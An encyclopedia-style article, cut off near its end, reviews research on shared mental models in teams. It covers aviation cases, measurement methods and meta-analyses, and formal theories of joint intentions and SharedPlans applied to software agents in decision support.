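# Shared mental models in teams and their use in agent-based decision support

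## What a shared mental model is

A shared mental model is the part of team members' understanding of their work and of one another that overlaps or fits together closely enough to give them the same expectations. Psychologists who study teams introduced the idea around 1990 to explain how some flight crews, surgical teams and military units coordinate while talking very little. Since about 2000, computer scientists have tried to give such models to software agents, which are programs that perceive a situation and act or advise without instructions at every step. The usual aim is decision support, in which the agent offers information, a recommendation or a warning and a person makes the final decision. It is still unclear whether sharing a model improves the joint decision or the gains come from something else the agent does.

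### A crew with no time to talk

In January 2009 an Airbus A320, US Airways flight 1549, struck a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet over New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls 12 seconds after the strike and five seconds later called for the checklist for a double engine failure. The first officer, Jeff Skiles, already had it out, according to Sullenberger's account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (2010). Skiles worked through the checklist while Sullenberger flew, spoke to air traffic control and looked for somewhere to land. Sullenberger told a hearing that June that the two had worked "almost intuitively in a very close-knit fashion" (ABC News, *Capt. Sully Sullenberger Recounts Landing on Hudson River*, 2009). They watched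 each other's actions and listened to each other's radio calls because they had no chance to talk through every decision.

Skiles could have the checklist ready because he knew what a captain does after losing both engines. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge a mental model. A person's mental model is their organised knowledge of how something works, such as a machine, a procedure or a colleague, and they use it to explain and predict what that thing or person does. When two people's models lead them to expect the same things, each can also predict what the other will need. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats this ability to anticipate teammates as the main value of a shared model.

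A single accident can illustrate the idea, but it is weak evidence for it. Both pilots had trained at the same airline, in fixed roles, and Sullenberger gave that training much of the credit. A first officer who has drilled the routine well might reach for a checklist without thinking about what the captain wants.

### Where the idea came from

Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who worked on training for the US Navy, proposed shared mental models in 1990 and set the idea out at length with Converse in 1993. They were responding to a gap in research on teams. Most earlier studies, according to *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* (Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, 1996), had concentrated on what observers could readily see, such as communication, and had largely ignored adaptability and the coordination of action. Yet Kleinman and Serfaty had described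 a simulated command task in which teammates working in pairs under heavy workload passed each other resources in good time, without requests or a spoken plan. They called this implicit coordination. Shared knowledge could explain it in a way that a count of messages could not, because teammates who draw their expectations from the same knowledge do not need to negotiate each step.

Communication still matters in this theory. Stout and colleagues distinguish situations in which a team can discuss strategy freely from those that allow few words or none. Teams build and refine their shared models mostly when they have time to talk, then rely on them when they don't.

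The need for a shared mental model is therefore greatest in what DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) call action-oriented teams, such as medical and military teams, whose members depend heavily on each other and work under time pressure. Decision-oriented teams, in fields like software design and management consulting, are at the other end of their spectrum. Decision support is used across this whole range, and an analyst with an hour to question an agent may need much less prior agreement with it than two pilots with three minutes need with each other.

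### The parts of the model

The 1993 paper proposed that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four models. Lim and Klein (2006) and many others have since restated this proposal.

| Model | What it covers | Example from a cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technology and how it behaves | Both pilots know that the auxiliary power unit can supply electricity when the engines cannot |
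| Task | Procedures, strategies, constraints and likely events | Both know which steps follow the loss of both engines |
| Team interaction | Roles, dependencies and the flow of information | Both know who flies, who reads the checklist and who calls the controller |
| Teammates | The skills, habits and weaknesses of particular people | The captain knows that this first officer is quick with checklists but new to the aircraft |

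Later researchers mostly work with two models instead of four. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) separated a task model, which includes equipment, from a team model, which covers both interaction and teammates. For example, a pilot's knowledge that a higher flap setting adds drag belongs to the task model, while the expectation that the first officer will reach for the checklist unprompted belongs to the team model. Two models are easier to measure than four, but combining interaction with teammates hides a difference that matters in a newly formed crew, whose members may know each other's roles thoroughly but nothing about each other as people.

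These headings sort knowledge by subject. Stout and colleagues, following Converse and Kahler, also sort it by kind: declarative knowledge of facts, procedural knowledge of steps and their order, and strategic knowledge of when a procedure applies and what to do if it fails. They expect strategic knowledge to matter most when conditions change quickly. One action on Flight 1549 supports this. Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, and the crew completed only about a third of it. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit immediately, although the checklist placed that step much later. The NTSB judged the step critical and noted that a crew following the printed order would never have reached it. However, the knowledge behind it may have been the captain's alone, and observers can easily confuse good individual judgement with a good shared model.

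### What "shared" can mean

The word "shared" has caused confusion because it can mean either held in common or divided among members. Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Team Knowledge*, preferred the term "team knowledge" partly to avoid this ambiguity. Members' models may be identical, or they may overlap, with a common core and a remainder that each member holds alone. They may also be complementary, with members knowing different things that together cover the task, or compatible, leading to expectations that do not conflict, however much of their content is the same.

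Identical models would defeat the purpose of most teams. A job usually needs a team because it is too complex for one person to master, so the members specialise. In Cooke and colleagues' example of a surgical team, the nurse and the surgeon need some knowledge in common, but the nurse does not need all of the surgeon's. Learning it would take the nurse years and add nothing to what the team knows. Klimoski and Mohammed, in an influential 1994 review, called completely overlapping models "dysfunctional" for this kind of work. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse also suspected that past some point more overlap encourages groupthink, in which members stop testing the group's view.

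Stout and colleagues suggest that the overlap in team members' knowledge should cover what information each member needs from the others and at what point in the task. Their example is a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot does not need to know in detail how the radar works, but should recognise when the radar scope is not showing a crucial piece of flight information, so as to supply it. Stout and colleagues add in a footnote that compatible knowledge matters, rather than overlap as such. They also admit that without experiments they could only rely on intuition to decide which knowledge a team must share.

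Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, represent each team member's mental model as a circle in a Venn diagram. In a team of three, every pair of circles can overlap even if no region is common to all three. Merry et al. also note that some mismatches are more dangerous than others. If two people each believe the other is responsible for a critical task, nobody does it, which is more dangerous than both doing it because each believes it is their own responsibility. The disagreement is equally large in both cases, so a measure of agreement alone would not distinguish them.

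### Similarity and accuracy

Similarity is how closely members' models agree with each other, and accuracy is how closely they agree with the facts, or with an expert's judgement where the facts are hard to establish. Cooke and colleagues illustrate both with an invented ten-question test for a pilot and a navigator. The two give the same answer to six questions, so their similarity is 60%. The pilot gets four right and the navigator six, so their average accuracy is 50%. Both get the same four right, so their other two matching answers are wrong. If they had given the same wrong answer to every question, their similarity would have been 100% and their accuracy zero.

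Something similar happened at Lexington, Kentucky, on 27 August 2006. The air traffic controller told the crew of Comair flight 5191 to take off from runway 22, but the pilots lined up on runway 26. The aircraft ran off the end, killing 49 of the 50 people on board, according to the NTSB's *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway Comair Flight 5191*. The investigators' findings, reproduced by the US aviation regulator FAA (2022), state that both pilots believed they were on runway 22. The airport surface and the cockpit had enough cues to correct them, but neither pilot cross-checked the aircraft's position, and by the time they sensed something was wrong they could no longer stop. Their agreement may have made the error harder to catch, since neither pilot did anything that would have surprised the other.

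Cooke and colleagues report that teams whose members have more similar knowledge have generally performed better in studies, but they consider it insufficient to measure similarity without also measuring accuracy. The same problem arises in designing agents, because an agent that adopts a person's mistaken picture of the situation becomes less useful even though its picture is now more similar to that person's.

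### Neighbouring ideas

The Comair pilots were wrong about their present position, and researchers usually call this kind of momentary understanding situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard definition is the perception of elements in the environment, the comprehension of their meaning and the projection of their status into the near future. Team situation awareness is the corresponding grasp of the current situation across a team. A mental model lasts longer, because members bring it to the task from training and experience and use it to interpret what they see. Pilots can have a sound model of how an autopilot disengages and still fail to notice when it does. In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Airlines flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft flew into the Florida Everglades.

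Transactive memory, a term from the psychologist Daniel Wegner, is a group's system for dividing up knowledge and keeping track of who knows what. It resembles the teammates component of a shared mental model, but a shared mental model also includes common knowledge of the work itself. A nurse who knows which surgeon to ask about a rare complication is using transactive memory, even if the nurse doesn't know the answer.

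Common ground is what people in a conversation mutually take to be established. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, follow Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan in describing it as something people build and repair through conversation. Shortly before flight 1549 reached the water, Skiles told Sullenberger that the flaps were at the second setting and asked whether he wanted more, and Sullenberger told him to stay at two. From then on, the setting was common ground. Both men could follow so short an exchange because their shared mental model already included knowledge such as what flaps do and who sets them.

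### The hypothesis for agents

Researchers extended the idea to machines as machines became harder to predict. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) contrasts an autopilot with a drone that replaces a human wingman. The autopilot performs a rigid function that is easy to check, so the pilot treats it as one of the aircraft's controls. The drone makes its own decisions, and the pilot has to wonder whether it recognises the same threats and will help when needed. In a human-agent team, where at least one person and one agent have interdependent parts in a common task, the agent therefore falls under two of the original headings, equipment and team. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, puts how the AI works under the equipment model and what it is good at under the team model.

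The case for building shared models into decision support is a chain of four claims:

1. The agent holds a model of the task, the team or both.
2. The agent's model matches the person's closely enough to give compatible expectations.
3. Because of this match, the person and the agent coordinate better.
4. Because they coordinate better, they reach better decisions.

Researchers still dispute whether software can share a mental model with a person. Lindley and colleagues distinguish human mental models, machine representations and the observable compatibility of action. Compatible action is the easiest of these to observe, but it does not require matching models. For example, a navigation device that announces every turn gives drivers the directions they need at the right moment, whether or not they already know the road. Good coordination also does not ensure a good decision, because two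 parties can exchange information smoothly and act together on a false belief.

One of two comparisons that test this chain is between a team that has the shared model and the same team without it, with everything else the agent does held constant. This is difficult because an agent that models its partner often also sends more information, issues reminders or does calculations. If the comparison team has no agent at all, any of these could account for the gain. Researchers must also confirm that the shared model differed between the two conditions. In 1986 Adelman and colleagues tried to vary shared models in teams of three students who defended a sector of space against simulated attackers, and found no benefit. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse later replied that the experiment had perhaps never manipulated shared models, since the teams seemed to have gained only a small portion of common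 knowledge. Critics can explain away any null result like this unless the experimenters measure the models as well as the performance.

The other comparison is between the team and its best member working alone. When the team does better than both the person alone and the agent alone, researchers call this complementary performance. In the National Academies committee's judgement, the common assumption that human-AI teams achieve it will hold only if people can understand and predict the AI system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its input and control it in time. Lyons and colleagues cite novice chess players who teamed up with an intelligent agent and outplayed masters. This is a gain over people alone, but complementary performance would also require the pair to beat the agent playing by itself.

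A shared mental model can improve a team's decisions and still leave the team less accurate than the agent alone. Suppose a person alone decides correctly in 70 of 100 cases and an agent alone in 85, while together they decide correctly in 75 without a shared model and 80 with one. Where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, the five extra correct decisions may still be worth having.

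## Studies of human teams: measuring shared models and linking them to performance

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from how a person relates a set of concepts, then calculate how similarly team members relate them. Most of the evidence that shared models help human teams comes from correlations between these similarity scores and measures of team performance. The size of the correlation depends partly on how researchers measure similarity.

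### From ratings to a score

In one common method, researchers analyze the task to produce a short list of important concepts. Each team member then independently rates how closely every pair of concepts is related. A list of n concepts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 concepts require 6 ratings and 14 require 91. Many researchers use a scale from 1 to 7. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (Van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) also quotes a scale from −4 to 4, on which a negative rating means that a high degree of one concept requires a low degree of the other.

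Suppose a dispatcher and a paramedic each rate how closely four concepts from an ambulance mission are related: the patient's condition, the urgency of the call, the route and the choice of hospital. They rate each pair from 1 (closely related) to 7 (unrelated), so a higher rating means the two concepts are further apart.

| Pair of concepts | Dispatcher | Paramedic |
|---|---|---|
| Condition and urgency | 1 (link) | 1 (link) |
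| Condition and route | 6 | 5 |
| Condition and hospital | 5 | 2 (link) |
| Urgency and route | 3 (link) | 3 (link) |
| Urgency and hospital | 2 (link) | 6 |
| Route and hospital | 2 (link) | 2 (link) |

The simplest score is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ratings, which here is 0.31. Researchers often calculate it with the quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) in the network analysis program UCINET. Ratings that share a concept are not independent, so the procedure also shuffles the concepts in one person's matrix many times to estimate how often a correlation this high would occur by chance.

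Pathfinder, another network program, first reduces each person's ratings to their essential connections, which the table marks as links. It keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no detour through other concepts is shorter. The dispatcher puts condition and hospital 5 apart, but the detour through urgency is 1 + 2 = 3, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. It also drops the dispatcher's link between condition and route, because 1 + 3 is less than 6. For the paramedic, it drops the links between condition and route and between urgency and hospital. Each person's network then has four links, three of which appear in both networks.

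The similarity score is X/(T − X), where X is the number of common links and T is the total number of links in the two networks. Here it is 3/(8 − 3) = 0.60. This is higher than the correlation because the size of a disagreement has no further effect once Pathfinder has selected the links. The networks also show that the disagreement is about the choice of hospital, which the dispatcher connects with urgency and the paramedic connects with the patient's condition.

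Researchers calculate accuracy the same way, but compare each member's network with an expert's instead of a teammate's. If the expert's network matched the paramedic's exactly, the paramedic would score 1 and the dispatcher 0.60, giving the team an average accuracy of 0.80.

In larger teams, researchers average the similarity scores of every pair of members, which can hide the fact that one person sees the job differently from everyone else. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) reports the scores for one team of eight soldiers. Two of the soldiers had a similarity of 0.53, while another scored between 0.08 and 0.24 with every other member. The choice between Pathfinder and QAP seems to matter less. Lim and Klein used both on 74 pairs of soldiers, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88.

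### Maps, card sorts and questionnaires

Rating 91 pairs is tedious, and relatedness ratings leave out cause and sequence. Concept maps capture some of this information. Researchers give members a set of concepts, usually actions, and ask them to arrange them in a meaningful order. In one laboratory study, Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) asked participants to lay out the ideal sequence of actions for themselves and each teammate. Lim and Klein considered this method workable for teams of two or three with well-defined tasks, but far too demanding for their soldiers. In card sorting, members sort cards describing critical incidents into piles that make sense to them.

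All these methods impose the researcher's concepts on the team. Two people may organise the same 14 statements identically and still differ about something the list omits. Cognitive mapping avoids this because researchers extract the concepts and their connections from what members say or write. However, it takes more work, and the person coding the text has to decide when two phrases mean the same thing.

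Questionnaires are much quicker. In some, members answer questions about the task or team on a fixed scale, and researchers score how closely the answers agree. In others, members say directly whether they share an understanding. Van Rensburg and colleagues developed a questionnaire of the second type, with 20 items on equipment, execution, interaction, team composition and time. Members can complete it in a few minutes, and because the items don't refer to any particular task, researchers can use it to compare a surgical team with a sales team.

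A questionnaire on perceived sharing records whether people think they agree, and they may be wrong. Even if they do agree, their shared belief may be false. The Comair pilots, for example, would have been right that they agreed about which runway they were on, but it was the wrong runway. Van Rensburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which perceived sharing was associated with team viability, roughly the team's ability to keep working together, while measured similarity was associated with performance. If that holds more widely, the two kinds of score are not interchangeable.

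### Student pairs in a flight simulator

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* is the best-known test of the link between shared models and performance. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly a series of missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. Each student separately completed matrices of paired comparisons about the task and the team, and the researchers used a network algorithm to score how far the partners' models converged. They also assessed team processes (coordination, cooperation and communication) and performance, including the number of targets each pair eliminated.

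Pairs whose models of either the task or the team were more similar went on to show better team processes and better performance. Team processes fully mediated the link with performance, meaning that once the analysis accounted for how well a pair coordinated, cooperated and communicated, the similarity of their models did not reliably help predict their results. This fits the theory that common knowledge helps a team by changing what its members do. These results in human teams also parallel two claims in the argument for agents, that matching models improve coordination and that better coordination improves the outcome.

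The direct relationship between similarity and performance in this experiment was weak and, according to Lim and Klein's summary, not statistically significant. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) lists a single study that used UCINET, with 56 teams, which is almost certainly this one. The paper gives the study's correlations as 0.17 with process and 0.14 with performance, both below the value of about 0.26 needed to pass the usual test of significance with 56 teams.

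A mediation analysis also assumes a causal order that it cannot prove. Mathieu and colleagues did not assign pairs to have similar or different models, so learning speed might explain why some pairs agreed more about the task, coordinated more smoothly and hit more targets.

The same group ran a similar laboratory study in 2005, which Lim and Klein also summarise. This time, similarity in the task model predicted both processes and performance, but similarity in the team model did not. Mathieu and colleagues also scored the quality of each team's models by comparing them with those of several experts, who did not all agree. Quality alone did not predict either one. Teams did best when their team models were both similar and of high quality.

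### Similarity and accuracy in combat teams

Lim and Klein studied the question outside the laboratory, in 71 Singapore Army combat teams of seven or eight soldiers doing compulsory service. The army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random, so they had not chosen friends or like-minded people as teammates. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier rated all 91 pairs among 14 statements about the task, such as "Team members understand the battlefield situation", and another 91 pairs about the team. Three army captains made the same ratings to provide the standard for accuracy.

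Three weeks later, the teams spent a day on a circuit in the jungle. They carried out six tasks, which included laying an ambush and evacuating the injured, and trained assessors rated the efficiency and quality of their work. All four scores correlated with these ratings:

| Score | Task model | Team model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity among members | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy against the experts | 0.42 | 0.23 |

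Accuracy in the task model had the highest correlation with performance, but this does not show that accuracy matters more than similarity. The two are hard to separate because members who all match the expert must also match each other, and in these teams accuracy and similarity correlated at more than 0.5. When Lim and Klein entered both task-model scores in one regression and allowed for differences between the three battalions, similarity had the larger coefficient (0.32 against 0.19). Together, the two task-model scores explained 19% of the variation in performance, compared with 10% for the two team-model scores.

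Lim and Klein also predicted that similar mental models would help teams more when the models were accurate. They found no sign of this, although they note that such interactions are hard to detect with 71 teams. The result still fits poorly with the theory, because soldiers who agree on a wrong plan should gain little from agreeing.

The standard of accuracy was imprecise because the captains' networks differed. Their average similarity was 0.71 for the task and only 0.59 for the team, so a soldier could depart from the averaged expert model and still agree with one of the experts. The soldiers' networks were much less similar, with an average of about 0.20. Even the better teams therefore shared only a modest proportion of links, at least among those that these statements could reveal.

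Mathieu and others found a different result for team models in another field study, of 422 air traffic controllers in 43 US Navy teams. Teams with similar task models tended to be more effective, but similar team models were associated with greater effectiveness only when task models were also similar. Collective efficacy, the team's belief in its own ability, mediated the link between task models and effectiveness, whereas coordination did so in the flight simulator. A simpler explanation may be that teams that know they are good are also more confident.

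### The pooled results

Meta-analyses combine the correlations from many studies and give larger studies more weight. Those in this field also correct for measurement error, which tends to make correlations look smaller than they are. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* combined 23 studies and found an average correlation between similarity and performance of 0.29 before correction and 0.33 after it. The corrected figure corresponds to about 11% of the variation in performance. The corrected correlation between similarity and team processes was 0.22, and it varied much more from study to study.

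It also varied by method. The table gives their corrected correlations, with the number of teams behind each.

| How researchers elicited the models | With team process | With performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (271 teams) | 0.23 (483 teams) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | 0.17 (208 teams) | 0.31 (411 teams) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (302 teams) | 0.39 (566 teams) |

Of these three methods, questionnaires had the strongest link with performance but no link with process. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus explain this by noting that questionnaires record what people know but not how they organise it. In their view, it is the organisation of knowledge that helps members coordinate. This is plausible, but most cells in the table rest on six studies or fewer, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against detailed comparisons between methods. The pattern is also hard to reconcile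 with full mediation. If shared models improve performance only through team processes, a measure with no relation to process should not be the best of the three at predicting performance. Either these questionnaires measure something other than a shared model, or shared models also affect performance through something other than the processes that researchers record.

The same two researchers published a broader meta-analysis that year, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2010), which covered 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition, including transactive memory, the knowledge of who knows what. Transactive memory had a stronger link with performance (0.44) than shared mental models did (0.32). Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) nearly doubled the number of studies in a continuation with the same main title, and the order reversed, with 0.29 for transactive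 memory and 0.39 for shared models. They suggest this is because teams have become more specialised and dispersed, but a change in the mix of studies would explain it just as well. The figure for shared models also combines similarity with accuracy, so it isn't an estimate of what agreement alone contributes.

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues also examined whether team cognition helps predict performance once cohesion and team processes are taken into account. Those two factors together accounted for 12% of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 17%. The increase of five percentage points is a more cautious estimate of team cognition's distinct contribution than the simple correlation, although the calculation combines averages from different sets of studies.

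*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), a more recent meta-analysis, covers 107 studies and 7,778 teams. The overall correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.35, again for shared models and transactive memory together. Niler and colleagues expected team cognition to matter most in teams that lack other things to hold them together, such as a clear leader or daily contact. Some results fit this expectation. The correlation was 0.35 in teams without a clear line of authority and 0.28 in teams with one, and it was 0.41 in teams that depended heavily on outsiders, compared with 0.32 in the rest.

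The correlation between shared mental models and performance was 0.35 for teams in one place, 0.27 for geographically dispersed teams and 0.23 for teams in one place that communicated through technology. It was 0.22 for teams whose members worked at different times and 0.36 for those whose members worked at the same time. Only three studies covered geographically dispersed teams, so that estimate could easily change, but it does not currently support the intuition that people who cannot see each other depend more on a shared model.

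### Whether the link is causal

Across several hundred correlations, teams with more similar or more accurate models tend to do better. This could happen in at least two ways even if the models don't help. Success may produce agreement, because a team that keeps winning has a clear example of what works and little reason to argue about it. Or a third factor, such as ability, a good trainer or time spent together, may produce both. Researchers partly accept the first explanation. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues describe the relation between shared cognition and team behaviour as reciprocal. Niler and colleagues also report from the earlier meta-analysis that the link with performance was stronger in non-experimental studies than in experiments, as one would expect if outside factors inflate it.

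Experimenters can address this by changing the models themselves, usually through cross-training, in which members learn about each other's jobs. Members can have a teammate's role explained to them, watch it demonstrated or do it themselves for a time. Marks, Sabella, Burke and Zaccaro (2002) tested cross-training in two experiments with student teams in military simulations. The training made members' models of how the team should interact more similar. More similar models were associated with better coordination and more help between members, and through these with better performance. Johnsen, Espevik and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinating Mechanisms Are More Important Than Team Processes*, cite another experiment in which teams of naval cadets performed significantly better after a single cross-training session.

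These experiments are better evidence than the correlational studies because the experimenters decided which teams received the training. They show that training can make members' models more similar, but they do not isolate the effect of that similarity on performance. A gunner who has practised driving has a better idea of what the driver expects, but also knows how to drive, understands the vehicle better and may feel more responsible for the whole crew. Any of these could improve the team's results, so the evidence linking similarity to performance is still correlational.

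A cleaner test would keep the quality of individual knowledge constant and vary only whether team members agree. For example, experimenters could find two equally good ways of organising a task, teach everyone in some teams the same one, and split the members of other teams between the two.

### Dispatchers and ambulance crews

Johnsen and colleagues studied 80 real emergency missions run from the emergency medical communication centre in Bergen, Norway. Each team consisted of a dispatcher and two ambulance workers, who could only talk to each other over a communication link. After each mission, the dispatcher rated the team's shared understanding, its trust, its overview of the situation, the complexity of the mission and satisfaction with the team's performance, marking a 100-millimetre line for each. Research assistants listened to the recordings and counted confirmations of messages and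 instances of five types of teamwork, such as leadership and support.

The dispatcher's rating of shared understanding correlated at 0.60 with satisfaction and at 0.56 with the rating of situational awareness. The counts of teamwork from the recordings did not correlate significantly with either. Johnsen and colleagues conclude that dispersed teams rely on a shared mental model more than on the processes that matter when people work face to face. This conclusion conflicts with the weaker correlations that Niler and colleagues found in dispersed teams.

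The dispatcher's general impression of the mission would explain the data at least as well, because a dispatcher who felt that it had gone well would tend to rate everything favourably. All the strong correlations with shared understanding are between ratings that one person made on one sheet within a few minutes. Shared understanding had a correlation of only 0.04 with teamwork on the recordings, a separate source. The researchers did not ask the ambulance workers whether they shared the dispatcher's understanding, or compare what the three people believed. The study also has no data on patients. Johnsen and colleagues acknowledge the single-item ratings and the reliance on the dispatcher, and explain that they could not interfere with emergency work.

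Trust is a further problem because it correlated more strongly with satisfaction (0.78) than shared understanding did (0.60), but the statistical model did not allow trust to affect satisfaction directly. For satisfaction, that model fitted the data poorly, with an index of 0.57 where about 0.95 counts as good. When trust is held constant, using the published correlations, the correlation between shared understanding and satisfaction falls to about 0.36. The two may still be related, but both are the dispatcher's impressions.

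### A construct or a metaphor

Some critics have doubted that a team can have a mental model at all. Richard Klimoski and Susan Mohammed raised this question in their 1994 review, "Team Mental Model: Construct or Metaphor?" At the time, writers often used the term to explain a good performance afterward, without having measured anything. That explanation is circular, because the good coordination it attributes to a shared model is also the evidence that the model exists. To be a scientific construct, a team mental model needs a definition that distinguishes it from similar ideas, a measure that does not depend on the performance it is meant to explain, and predictions that could fail. Klimoski and Mohammed thought it could meet such requirements, but that researchers had not yet done the work.

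Mohammed returned to the question in 2010 with Lori Ferzandi and Katherine Hamilton. Their review of the following 15 years, "Metaphor No More", concluded that team mental models were more than a metaphor. By then researchers had agreed on the broad division into task and team models, could measure them before the performance being studied, and had found links with outcomes in both the laboratory and the field. This answers the charge of circularity. Lim and Klein's scores, for instance, were collected three weeks before the assessment and came from different people, so they could have turned out to be unrelated to it.

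The reply is less convincing on whether researchers are all measuring the same thing. If they are, different methods should give similar results. Pathfinder and QAP agree, but both are calculated from the same ratings. There is much less evidence that ratings, concept maps and questionnaires would rank teams in the same order, and their different relations with team process suggest that they might not. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus recommend using several methods on the same teams to find out. Twelve years later, van Rensburg and colleagues still said that results from different kinds of team were difficult to compare.

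### Knowledge or interaction

Nancy Cooke, whose work on measuring team knowledge helped to establish the field, later raised a more radical objection. In 2013, she, Gorman, Myers and Duran set out a theory of interactive team cognition, which holds that team cognition is an activity, that researchers should study it at the level of the whole team, and that it cannot be separated from its context. On this view, a team thinks when its members exchange information, notice problems and adjust to each other, so comparing their answers to a questionnaire does not measure team cognition.

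The theory leads to different measurements. An experimenter might cut a radio channel partway through a mission and observe whether information still reaches the person who needs it, and by what route. Averages over pairs of team members are of little use here, because two teams with the same knowledge can respond very differently to losing the channel. The theory also implies that the content and timing of a software agent's messages matter more than whether its model matches its teammates'.

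Defenders of shared models can reply that interaction needs an explanation too. Two pilots from the same airline can coordinate on their first flight together because they arrive with the same procedures and expectations. The flight simulator result is consistent with both views. Similar knowledge was associated with better performance, as the older theory predicts, but only through how the pairs worked together, which is where Cooke and her co-authors would look for an explanation.

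Researchers who measure team interaction still have to infer what people know. *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* covers 19 studies that tried to estimate shared mental models without interrupting the team, mostly from speech. To decide which teams had the stronger model, 26% of the studies relied on the participants' experience, 21% on the phase of the task and 21% on experts' subjective assessments. A speech measure that distinguishes experienced teams from new ones may reflect a shared model or some other effect of experience.

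## Formal definitions of a model shared between people and software

Researchers who measure shared models assume that each team member already has one. The designer of a software agent has to create the agent's model by deciding what it will store about its task and teammates, when it will update that information and how it will use it. Computer scientists began working on such questions around 1990, mostly without using the term "shared mental model". They started by asking what the members of a team must believe and intend for their separate actions to count as teamwork.

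### Joint intentions

Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they are not a team. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast them with drivers who decide to travel as a convoy and seem to act more like a single agent with its own goals. They had worked out the logic of this difference a year earlier with a third colleague.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, describe a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to play their part as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. These intentions are not enough to keep the convoy together. If A realises they don't know where B lives, A's intention lapses and A can speed away. Even if neither driver would do such a thing, B may misread one of A's turns as a sign that A has given up, and make other plans.

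Levesque and colleagues therefore require more. In their definition, x and y have a joint commitment to a goal p if three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants p to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each has at least a "weak goal" towards p, and this lasts until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone.

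Mutual belief, written MB(x, y, p), means that x and y both believe p, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. A member has a weak goal if they still want p, or if they have privately found out that p is already true or can never be true and want to make this mutually believed.

Under this definition, B cannot turn off at a familiar road without telling A. B's goal changes from following A to letting A know that B no longer needs to follow, and until B signals, A has to assume that B is still behind. A joint intention is the agents' joint commitment to perform an action together while mutually believing that they are doing so.

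The theory predicts that teammates will need to talk whenever one of them privately learns something that settles whether the goal will be reached. An agent built on this principle would warn its user as soon as it found that their shared plan could not work, even if the agent's own part was going well.

### SharedPlans

Joint intentions determine when a team may give up a goal, but they leave open how the members divide the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, address this in their theory of SharedPlans, which extends a 1990 version by Grosz and Sidner. In their main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. To have a SharedPlan for dinner, they need:

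- a mutual belief about the recipe, here MB(Kate, Dan, dinner = appetiser + lasagna + dessert)
- an intention on each side that the dinner gets made, and that the other person succeeds with their part
- a plan for each part, namely Kate's own plan for the appetiser, Dan's for the lasagna and a smaller SharedPlan for the dessert

Dan intends *to* make the lasagna, but he can only intend *that* Kate's appetiser turns out well. This second kind of intention still requires him to raise the problem with her if he notices that they will both need the same pan at the same time. The 1990 version did not adequately commit partners to each other's success.

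How much Kate and Dan must know in common depends on the part of the dinner. Kate does not need Dan's lasagna recipe, just as the nurse in Cooke and colleagues' example does not need all of the surgeon's knowledge. The details of the dessert, however, must be mutual. The plan may also be partial. For example, Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without having found a recipe. Grosz and Kraus note that collaborators can help fill such gaps. CAST, an agent architecture of the early 2000s, later used a team's plan to define an information need formally.

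Neither theory models human limits. A real Dan might forget about the pan, or be too busy with the lasagna to notice the conflict. Levesque and colleagues assume that members have perfect insight into their own beliefs and goals, that their beliefs are consistent, and that they can always reach the right mutual belief. The last assumption fails even for machines if messages can get lost. When A sends B news, A cannot be sure that B received it, B cannot be sure that A received the acknowledgement, and no number of further messages can establish the mutual belief. Grosz and Kraus call their specifications normative and do not claim to describe human collaboration completely.

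The two theories also needed more work before they could be implemented as software. Grosz and Kraus intended theirs as a specification for designers, not as a program. They cite Jennings, who adapted the logic of joint intentions for industrial multi-agent systems, as evidence that such specifications are useful when agents have incomplete information and conditions change unpredictably.

### Models as answers to questions

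In 2010, the computer scientists Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen proposed a definition of a shared mental model that applies to both people and software. They treat a model as a source of answers to questions. The definition depends only on the answers, whether a person recalls them from memory or a program retrieves them from a database.

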